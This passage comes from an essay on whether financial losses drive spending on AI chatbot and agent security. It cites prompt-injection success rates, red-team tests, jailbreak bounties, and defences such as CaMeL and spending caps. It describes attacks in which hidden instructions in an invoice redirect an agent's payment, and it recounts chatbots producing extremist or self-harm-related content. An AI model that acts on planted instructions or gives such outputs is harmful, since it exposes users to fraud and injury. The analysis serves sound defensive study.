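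Event studies are much worse at measuring how long the damage lasts. Over a year, ordinary movements in one company's shares can easily exceed 30%, which would hide a permanent loss of 0.5%. These studies also cover only listed companies whose breaches became public, and they leave out harm to people who don't own shares. A stolen customer list is much worse than a silly answer from a chatbot, so estimates based on breaches probably overstate the losses from ordinary chatbot embarrassments.

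### Grok and its government customers

xAI was privately owned when its chatbot Grok caused a worse scandal than either of Google's, so no daily share price recorded the reaction. On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed posts, apologised, and blamed a faulty update that had made Grok echo extremist posts by X's users. A Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's content that week, over insults to President Erdoğan and others.

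The posts had a mixed effect on xAI's government business. On 14 July, less than a week after the scandal, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Wired reported in August that the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, had dropped xAI from a planned deal because of the posts. But in September the General Services Administration agreed to offer Grok to agencies at 42 cents each for 18 months. At that price, the delay cost xAI almost no immediate revenue.

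Regulators reacted more strongly when Grok began altering photographs of real people to undress them, around the end of 2025. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British and EU regulators opened investigations. The July posts had offended millions of people, but the altered photographs harmed identifiable victims and may have broken laws on intimate images, a legal risk that a chatbot can create without access to a bank account.

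### Character.AI and the deaths of minors

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, many of them created by other users. Two former Google employees, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded it in 2021. By March 2023, investors valued it at more than $1 billion even though it had no revenue, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

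In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.ai, its founders and Google. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself because of his intense relationships with the site's chatbots. Other families then sued, accusing the platform of giving their children sexual content or encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed.

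Faced with mounting lawsuits, Character.AI gave up part of its business when it decided to cut off young people's access to its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Their open-ended chats were to end by 25 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, said he hadn't seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation.

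In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several of the lawsuits, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The agreement covered five cases, including Garcia's. The court dismissed her case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies didn't disclose what they paid.

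Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and then put itself up for auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the company's platform, brand and models, at over $32 million. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The court has scheduled a hearing on both deals for 7 and 8 December.

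Regulators may still affect the sale. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) wants the court to pause the sale of the models and data until it knows whether the company had a legal right to the underlying data. The buyer won't receive the accounts of users under 18.

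### How much of the failure was due to the lawsuits

The company's explanations for its bankruptcy differ in emphasis. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had debts of more than $50 million and attributed its failure to high development costs. A court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) lists high costs first, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

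Character.ai's accounts support ranking high costs first among the causes of its losses. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports Adams's sworn declaration that the company had revenue of $5.3 million in August 2026 and was losing about $8 million to $9 million a month. From January to August, it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month in total. At its August revenue, it would have lost at least $4 million a month even with no legal bills. Legal costs can therefore explain at most about half of the monthly loss, and probably much less, because that half also includes marketing and all other expenses.

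Character.AI's losses also began before the lawsuits. In January 2024, nine months before Garcia sued, subscriptions brought in about $0.6 million, while computing cost an average of $13.8 million a month that year. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company considered its business unsustainable even without its legal problems.

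Character.AI had also lost much of its billion-dollar valuation before the first lawsuit could affect it. Shazeer, de Freitas and dozens of employees returned to Google in 2024 under a $2.7 billion deal. According to Capital Brief, Character.AI then largely stopped building its own models because better-funded rivals could outspend it. The gap between the $1 billion valuation and the $52 million bid at auction is therefore much larger than what the lawsuits cost.

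But the lawsuits could have been decisive even if they weren't the largest expense. An AI company can lose money for years if investors keep funding it, and according to Rijo's summary of the declaration, lawsuits and regulators scared investors away. According to *Character.AI Weighs Sale or New Funding Amid Legal and Cost Pressures*, in 2025 the company was looking for a buyer or for hundreds of millions of dollars in new funding at a valuation above $1 billion. OpenAI also faces lawsuits from the families of teenagers who died, yet it has continued to raise money. The most likely explanation is that Character.AI's costs made it dependent on investors, and its legal problems made investors harder to find.

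The age limit seems to have done less damage. Total revenue peaked in August 2026, nine months after the company stopped open-ended chats with minors, though it might have been higher without the limit.

The Character.AI lawsuits are the strongest evidence that chatbots can bring a company more than embarrassment. Its chatbots couldn't pay anybody or change an account, and the harm came from their words alone. The lawsuits are weaker evidence about security spending, because nobody had hijacked the chatbots. A defence against prompt injection wouldn't have helped Sewell Setzer, but age checks and better handling of suicidal users might have. A car dealer whose chatbot books brake repairs also has much less reason to expect such lawsuits than a company that offers teenagers companionship.

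### When misuse hurts somebody else

Some people who work on AI safety argue that serious misuse of a chatbot would threaten its developer's whole business. If criminals used a model for large-scale fraud, or a terrorist used one to help make a biological weapon, customers might leave and governments might restrict public access to powerful models. Developers earn much of their money by selling that access. A developer who believes this has a commercial reason to find dangerous weaknesses early, for example by offering safety bounties.

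The argument is most convincing for a disaster that everyone can trace to one model. Most misuse is smaller and harder to trace, and its victims are often not the developer's customers, so they can't respond by switching to a competitor. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Six days later it announced $13 billion in new investment at a valuation of $183 billion. Investors had probably agreed the terms before the report, but they evidently didn't see the misuse as a reason to withdraw.

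New restrictions would also apply to every developer, including those that had prevented misuse. A developer that spends on prevention therefore protects its competitors' business as well as its own, so each developer has a reason to spend less than it would if they all decided together.

The families who sued Character.AI had advantages that victims of fraud or extortion usually lack. Their children had used the chatbots, the company was easy to identify, and saved conversations showed what the chatbots wrote. Even so, anyone with an unsettled claim against Character.AI must now compete with its other creditors for the proceeds of the sale.

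## How companies have changed their spending and their agents' powers

Few companies publish what they spend on securing AI agents, and fewer explain what prompted the spending. Anyone testing whether losses drive this spending has to use indirect evidence, such as surveys of security staff, AI developers' published attack rates, their bounties for reports of flaws, and the powers they give their agents or take away.

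### Surveys of security staff

A Cloud Security Alliance survey found that 92% of security professionals were worried about the impact of AI agents, according to Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026). The figure doesn't measure spending, and the respondents could have been worried about a criminal's agent breaking into a network, a company's own agent deleting files by mistake, or an outsider hijacking that agent.

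SailPoint, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, published a survey of about 350 IT professionals in May 2025. In it, 96% considered AI agents a growing risk, but 98% said their organisations planned to expand their use of agents within a year. Only 44% had policies for securing them. SailPoint benefits if customers believe agents are both risky and unavoidable, which is a reason for some scepticism about the exact percentages. Still, most respondents must have given both answers, which suggests that concern about agents rarely stops a company from adding more of them.

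There is little data on delayed projects. The research firm Gartner forecast in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. It didn't estimate how many cancellations each reason would cause, and only inadequate risk controls have much to do with security.

None of these figures compares spending on agents with spending on chatbots. No one seems to have published a survey that tests the claim by asking companies what they spent on each and what led to the last increase.

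A better test is to review the agents themselves, as the AI Risk Quadrant did in the second quarter of 2026. It scored 100 agents on how easily attackers could reach them, how much damage they could do and how strong their defences were. Only 11 combined high exposure with strong defences. The score doesn't measure whether agents "survive a single hostile document", so it doesn't support Tech Times' headline claim that only 11% do. The 11 also exclude any agent that attackers can hardly reach, however safe it is.

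Coding agents and agents that operate a computer were the most exposed, could do the most damage and had the weakest defences. If larger potential losses reliably led to more protection, they would have had the strongest. One explanation is that the losses fall on the customers, not on the company selling the agent. Another is that these agents are very hard to protect without making them useless. In one version of the Gordon-Loeb model, a company rationally spends little on a system that is nearly impossible to defend.

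### Attack rates in the developers' own reports

AI developers are making measurable efforts to protect agents from manipulation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, calls preventing prompt injection one of the company's highest priorities for agents and reports attack success rates with and without extra safeguards. In the coding and computer-screen tests, these safeguards are probes that inspect what the agent reads before the model acts on it. The browsing test adds a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls.

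| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, no extra safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, no extra safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
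| Browsing the web | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

For the coding tests, the security company Gray Swan trained an attacking program on the same 40 scenarios later used to test the model, and gave it 200 attempts at each. The probes stopped more than three quarters of the stronger attacker's attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The probes therefore help most at companies that block a suspicious sender after a few tries.

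Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions, because criminals rarely know the exact set-up they are attacking and risk detection with every attempt. The browsing test is too lenient, because its attacks came from earlier work against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to the new safeguards. None of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate for those attacks could still be as high as about 0.3%, and a new kind of attack might succeed more often.

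Earlier results show that an attack's success depends heavily on the attacker's strength. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, VentureBeat reported, and all 200 attempts against it in a coding test failed. In a computer-screen test, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and within 200 attempts the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. Seven months later, the attacker broke only 2 of 14 computer-screen scenarios on Fable 5.1, which looks like progress even if the tests weren't identical. But a stronger attacker broke nearly every coding scenario, so the earlier 0% was probably due in large part to a weak attacker.

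Gray Swan also ran 1,804 attacks from its public competitions against models from several developers. An attacker had a 1.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Fable 5.1, and a 9.2% chance against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant rival model. Most other rival models had rates between 24% and 53%. Anthropic chose to publish this comparison, which favors its own model, but an outside company ran the tests, and the card leaves out models that participants had attacked in the competitions because those attacks would have put them at an unfair disadvantage.

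According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. The figures come from OpenAI's October safety update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). A buyer can't use them to tell whether GPT-6 Sol is safer than Fable 5.1, because the two companies used different attacks.

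These reports show that developers compete on resistance to prompt injection, but not how much they spend on it or whether a loss prompted the work.

### How one safeguard weakened another

Most of Fable 5.1's failures in the coding tests happened because of a safeguard with a different purpose, which is to keep users from getting help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. When Anthropic's classifiers detect such a topic, an older model answers instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to the older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was on one of those requests rather than the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

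Only requests that look like cyberattacks go to the older model, so the two groups of requests differ and the comparison somewhat exaggerates Fable's advantage. But this routing, meant to prevent misuse by customers, did leave those customers more exposed to attacks by others. It also made Fable 5.1 do worse than the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 in some tests.

Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to prevent misuse, because governments can restrict a model that helps criminals. If an outsider hijacks a customer's coding agent, the customer bears most of the loss. The conflict between the two safeguards may have been an engineering oversight, so it doesn't show that Anthropic put its own risk first. Anthropic says it is working on the problem, and it has since released a newer model, Fable 5.2.

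### A switch that takes powers away

In February 2026 OpenAI gave some of its business customers an optional setting that reduces what ChatGPT can do. The setting turns off agent mode, live connections to other services and file downloads, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). It also limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that an attacker can't make ChatGPT send private data to a website. OpenAI extended the setting to personal accounts in June.

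Lockdown Mode uses ordinary software to close the routes data could leave through, so it doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. Willison (2026), who devised the "lethal trifecta" test, approved of this approach. He also pointed out that the setting's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against determined data thieves.

The setting is less useful against fraud. OpenAI warns, on a help page that Willison quotes, that an injection in an uploaded file can still affect an answer's accuracy. If an employee uploads the $48,000 invoice and asks where to send the money, ChatGPT might still give the criminal's account number, and the employee would then make the payment.

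OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended it for people at elevated risk and acknowledged "tradeoffs on functionality and utility". Other users keep a version that is more useful but less protected. OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features, such as internet access for its coding agent, and admits that the industry's defences don't yet fully address those risks. The label helps users decide whether to accept a risk, but it doesn't make an attack less likely or less costly.

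Sellers of security products make similar admissions. Mick McNeil, who runs Deliverance AI, which sells banks a system for controlling agents, said that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*). His company limits each agent's tools and data, and he said that in its deployments agents make recommendations and people approve anything significant. He declined to describe any case in which this had stopped an attack.

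### What developers pay to hear about

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw so that a company can fix it. AI developers offer bounties for attacks on agents and, less often, for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules against harmful answers). The table draws on *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 forum post, and *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

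| Programme | What qualifies | Reward | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents | Injections and other flaws that lead an agent to cause material harm | $250 on average in recent months | The attack should work at least half the time |
| Google, AI products | Harmful actions, data leaks and similar attacks | Up to $20,000 | Jailbreaks don't qualify |
| OpenAI, biology | One jailbreak that gets answers to all five test questions | $25,000 | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement, for about three months |
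| Anthropic, biology | New jailbreaks that work on a set of harmful questions | Up to $35,000 | By application or invitation, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | None | Anyone can report, but must agree with Anthropic on when to publish |

Companies' programmes for reporting security flaws give some support to the claim about incentives. OpenAI and Google can reward someone who reports an attack that makes an agent leak a customer's emails, but they pay nothing for a jailbreak that only makes a chatbot insult people. Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks from their programmes.

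But the largest rewards are for getting chatbots to give answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. This doesn't require an agent, and most of the victims would be strangers to the company. OpenAI's agent programme had rewarded only six reports since July 2025. The main explanation in the forum post is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, though few researchers may know about the programme, or OpenAI may be judging reports strictly.

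The 50% requirement could also exclude some expensive attacks. If a hidden instruction works on one invoice in ten, a criminal who sends it to 100 companies would get ten payments, or $480,000 at $48,000 each. OpenAI's rules leave room for less reliable attacks with a high impact, but put the burden of proof on the researcher.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that outside pressure, not the severity of the danger, determines which programmes are open. Their best evidence is that Anthropic treats biology and cyberattacks differently. Researchers who find biological jailbreaks have to apply, sign an agreement and stay silent even after Anthropic fixes the problem. The cyberattack programme has no such agreement, and researchers can warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic opened it after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch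 because of the model's cyberattack capabilities.

The timing makes their explanation plausible, but there is another reason to keep biological jailbreaks secret. A published jailbreak could help someone make a weapon before developers have fixed every affected model. This risk justifies temporary secrecy, which is normal in computer security, but it is a weaker argument for never disclosing a jailbreak that no longer works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have also had frustrating experiences with the system they criticise. Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

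They also warn that a developer may avoid acknowledging a report because the record could help someone sue it for negligence. Fear of a large loss then discourages the developer from looking for flaws. Stricter liability could therefore increase spending on lawyers as well as on security, unless courts also penalise developers that ignore warnings.

The suspension of Fable 5 was a financial loss for Anthropic as well as an embarrassment. Nobody had stolen money through a hijacked agent, but the company couldn't sell access to its new model while the suspension lasted. A developer has as much reason to prevent that loss of revenue as any other.

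### The cost of training a model to resist

In 2024, training models to resist attacks looked possible but very expensive. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024) describes experiments at FAR.AI, the safety research group Gleave leads. The researchers used small language models that sorted text into two categories, such as spam and ordinary email. Attackers tried to make the models choose wrongly by adding text to the end of a message.

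Making the model about a thousand times larger reduced the attack's success rate on the spam task from around 90% to 10%, but size helped much less on some other tasks. Adversarial training was more efficient than enlarging the model. The researchers attacked the model, added the attacks to its training data with ordinary examples, retrained it and repeated the process. When they doubled the computing used for this training, an attacker needed twice as much computing to reach the same success rate.

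However, the defender had to spend orders of magnitude more than the attacker. If $1 million of training forced an attacker to spend $1,000, raising that to $2,000 would take another $1 million. The comparison is slightly unfair to the defender, because one round of training protects every customer who uses the model. But thousands of other attackers can also copy one attacker's discovery.

The full results, published by Nikolaus Howe, Gleave and colleagues in 2025, showed that attackers still had the advantage on every model studied, but that larger models with adversarial training might eventually reverse it. The model trained in *SecPO* resisted strong attacks far better than an earlier defended model. But after longer and more varied training, Gray Swan's attacker raised its success rate on Fable 5.1's coding scenarios from 9% to 57%, which fits the 2024 finding that attackers who use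 more computing succeed more often. Anthropic's results don't include computing budgets for either side, so they can't show whether defence now takes less computing relative to attack.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A deployer can't retrain somebody else's model, but it can change the software around it. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It works in three steps:

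1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for carrying it out.
2. A second model reads the untrusted material, such as an invoice, and extracts the needed facts. It can't call any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each fact came from, and checks the company's rules before every action.

A sentence hidden in an invoice can't add a step that changes the supplier's bank details, because the program was complete before anyone opened the invoice. The sentence could still supply a false account number if the company's rules let the agent take account numbers from invoices. The attack would fail if the rules required account numbers to come from the company's own records.

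On AgentDojo, a test in which agents use tools such as email and banking, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with formal guarantees against the attacks it covers. It completed fewer tasks than an undefended agent, which managed 84%, and needed nearly three times as many tokens.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If an ordinary agent used 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens on an invoice, each invoice would cost 24 cents to process. CaMeL's extra tokens would raise that to about 67 cents, so a company that processes 10,000 invoices a year would pay about $4,300 more.

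In the insurance example, the expected loss from 10,000 invoices was $4,800 a year. Even if CaMeL stopped every attack, it would barely pay for itself, and employees would also have to finish the tasks it couldn't. If losses were ten times as likely, the extra cost would be easy to justify, but few companies could tell which probability applied to them.

### Spending caps and human approval

A spending cap is cheaper, but nobody seems to have published a test of how caps affect attack success rates. Caps mainly reduce the size of the loss. If the manufacturer's agent can pay at most $5,000 a day without approval, an employee has to approve the $48,000 payment. An attacker who knows the limit might ask for $4,900 instead and try again the next day, so the company still has to notice the first theft to prevent the next one.

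Human approval can prevent the theft if the person checks something the attacker doesn't control. Suppose the manufacturer receives 200 invoices a week and six contain new bank details. If each call takes ten minutes, an employee can phone those six suppliers in an hour, and the other 194 invoices go through without delay. Some insurers already require such calls.

Requiring approval is much less effective when an agent asks for it constantly. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But someone who approves nearly everything may stop reading the requests, and an attack can succeed if they approve a single harmful one.

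Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether to block each action. By September it was the default in Claude Code. In the browsing test, auto mode reduced successful attacks on Fable 5.1 from 29 to none. It also saves users time, so a company can let its agents do more without supervision. Lockdown Mode, by contrast, improves security by restricting what agents can do.

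### Why companies keep releasing agents that can buy things

On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Customers on more expensive plans had had them since September. Dots can act on their own initiative to browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. A Dot with access to a user's email therefore has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Less than ten months earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged that the industry couldn't yet fully address the risks of some features that connect to the internet.

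The potential revenue helps explain this decision. A subscriber pays $240 a year. If the average theft cost $500 and OpenAI reimbursed every victim, nearly half of its subscribers would have to be robbed each year before refunds exceeded subscription revenue. OpenAI's profit is much smaller than its revenue, so a lower theft rate would be enough to erase it. But payment rules leave most of these losses with users, merchants and banks, so thefts would hurt OpenAI mainly by driving away customers.

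Expected revenue therefore best explains why companies keep releasing agents that can spend money. Even a widely reported breach doesn't seem to stop them. Meta switched off its support assistant after the Instagram takeovers in the spring, but by 21 October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, its personal agent, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. Meta may have learned from the breach and made Muse safer.

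Losses have had a clearer effect on what particular agents are allowed to do. Bankr blocked commands from Grok after the theft from Grok's wallet, and Meta began reviewing its other account-recovery systems. Such changes can be cheap and may never appear in a security budget. They are also narrow, and other agents are gaining authority. Google's payment protocol now supports purchases made while the buyer is absent, and Claude Code asks for permission less often than it used to.

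Whether losses drive investment is hardest to test for deployers, because there are no good figures on their spending. Developers have clearly invested in training, probes and outside tests, but mostly to prevent losses their customers would bear. They have a reason to do this if customers will choose a safer agent over a cheaper or more capable one. In that case, expected revenue explains both their spending on security and the release of Dots.
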